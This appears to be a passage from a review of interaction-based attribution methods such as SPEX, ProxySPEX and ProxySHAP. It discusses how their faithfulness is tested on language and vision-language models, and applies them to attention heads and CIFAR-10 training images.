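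A stricter position is that some masks shouldn't be used to test attributions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input within a given tolerance and training has prepared the model for the kind of altered input used in the test. If a model was fine-tuned on complete reviews, a review with half its text replaced by a placeholder for unknown words probably fails the second condition. An explanation could then have a high R² because it describes how the model reacts to placeholders.

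### Removing the highest-ranked features

For the removal test, Kang and colleagues use the explanation to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most. They then remove these features and measure the size of the change as a share of the original output.

An explanation that captures redundancy between features can score better on this test. Suppose a model outputs 2·max(x₁, x₂) + 1.2·x₃, and all three features are present. The Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1.2. Removing the two features with the highest scores takes out x₃ and one of the redundant pair, which lowers the output from 3.2 to 2. Someone using an explanation that includes the interaction would remove x₁ and x₂ instead, which lowers the output to 1.2.

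In this test, SPEX performed about as well as second-order indices on short reviews. It beat all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 features. On longer inputs, it was compared only with single-feature methods and beat them all. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX identified more influential features than LASSO on all four of their tasks. With the same number of model runs, SPEX beat LASSO only on sentiment, because it had too few masks for the other tasks.

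Choosing the best set of r features from an explanation with interactions requires a search. Butler and colleagues convert the Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients and give each one a yes-or-no variable, which can be "yes" only if all the coefficient's features remain. Standard optimization software can then find the best set. For LASSO, they rank the features by the size of their scores.

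The percentage change depends on where the output's zero lies. If a logit falls by 1, the change is 20% when it started at 5 and 200% when it started at 0.5. Averages can therefore depend heavily on inputs for which the model was nearly undecided.

Some removal tests are also biased by how much text they keep. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that use a token's score as the probability of keeping it. In these tests, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the same number of features for every method.

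*ICE* (2026) tests attention and gradient methods on seven language models by removing the top 20% of tokens, and concludes that measured faithfulness depends on how the tokens are removed. It doesn't test interaction methods, but their scores also depend on the model's outputs for masked text, so they too require a choice of how to remove tokens.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* notes that models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. If a model learned the answer to a HotpotQA question in training, removing the sentences marked as evidence may have little effect on its answer, in which case an explanation that gives those sentences low scores would be correct.

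### A trolley and a basketball

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. They added that pulling the lever might strain a person who hasn't stretched, and asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull it. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

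SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem, which these words together evoke. The SPEX result fits this explanation better than the SHAP scores, because it connects the words that make the problem recognizable. But Kang and colleagues did not test the explanation, for example by replacing "trolley" with "cart".

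Kang and colleagues tested a SPEX explanation by editing a prompt that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative individual scores to many words in the prompt's final sentence, which was about stretching, although that sentence should make the correct answer easier. Deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking interaction because they checked the explanation against a new result. However, the result comes from a single prompt, and the model still got most answers wrong.

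Researchers used SHAP and SPEX to explain a caption by LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model had captioned a photograph "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into 48 cells and blurred different combinations of them. SHAP highlighted the cells with the dog and the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones among different parts of the dog.

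The negative interactions make sense as redundancy, because one part of a dog may be enough to recognize it. Kang and colleagues interpret the positive ones as evidence that the model understands the dog is playing with the ball. This inference depends on the scale of the output. If the model recognized the two objects separately, the probability of a caption naming both would be roughly a product of one factor for each object, so the dog and the ball would interact even if the model did not understand play. On a logarithmic scale, these separate contributions would add, so a positive interaction would be more informative. Kang and colleagues indicate that they used log probabilities, which makes their interpretation more plausible, but the interaction could still mean only that one object helps the model identify the other.

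### Attention heads and training images

The same methods can explain which parts of a model matter. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, working on three neighboring layers (96 heads) at a time. They fitted the explanation to the model's accuracy on 120 history questions, used it to choose the best set of heads of a given size, and tested that set on the remaining 111 questions.

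ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both LASSO and the best of 5,000 randomly chosen sets, in early, middle and late layers and at every set size tested. This test is useful because it measures accuracy on new questions, rather than agreement with people or fit to the same kind of masks. However, each question accounts for almost a percentage point of accuracy, so small differences may be due to chance. The learned Fourier coefficients suggest that interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, matter more in later layers.

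Butler and colleagues also treated each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, as a feature. The value function was how strongly a network favored the correct class of a test image when trained on only some of the training images. They reused results from 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained on random halves of the data.

For 60 test images, ProxySPEX identified pairs of training images that were redundant, often because they looked nearly identical. It also found pairs that seemed to help the network more together than separately. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for finding these helpful pairs is a heuristic that also selected some redundant pictures of birds.

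I find this application less convincing than the one with attention heads. Butler and colleagues report the interactions as Möbius coefficients, which describe the effect of two images when no other training images are present. Every network in the data was trained on about 25,000 images, so these scores extrapolate far beyond the observed data. The Banzhaf interaction index would have been better, because it averages over training sets similar to the ones they used. There are also about 1.25 billion possible pairs, and the evidence that ProxySPEX chose the right ones is mainly that they look reasonable.

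### Tests on newer models

There appears to be no published comparison of interaction methods on a leading language model released in 2026. The closest is the ProxySHAP study by Thies and colleagues, which compares several estimators on older or smaller models. One of these is CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021. They explained CLIP's outputs for 200 image-caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 features. They estimated order-two Faith-Banzhaf scores with ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX and FIxLIP's regression, using 1,000 to 100,000 model runs.

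Thies and colleagues tested the explanations by adding the highest-ranked features to an empty input and removing them from a complete one. If an explanation is good, the match between image and caption improves quickly as features are added and worsens quickly as they are removed, so the area between the two curves is large. ProxySHAP gave the best combination of explanation quality and computing time on both versions of CLIP tested, and the results were similar when measured by R². Since all three methods estimate the same kind of score, the test compares how well they estimate it, not how they define interaction.

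In 2025, Baniecki and colleagues compared explanations of different orders on trained language and image models and reported that second-order explanations did better than single-feature ones on MS COCO and ImageNet. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies their approach to a biomedical vision-language model.

*ICE* (2026) evaluates language models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, none with more than eight billion parameters. Interaction methods can in principle be applied to larger models, since Kang and colleagues needed only the probabilities of "true" and "false" to explain GPT-4o mini. The main obstacle is the number of model runs each explanation needs.
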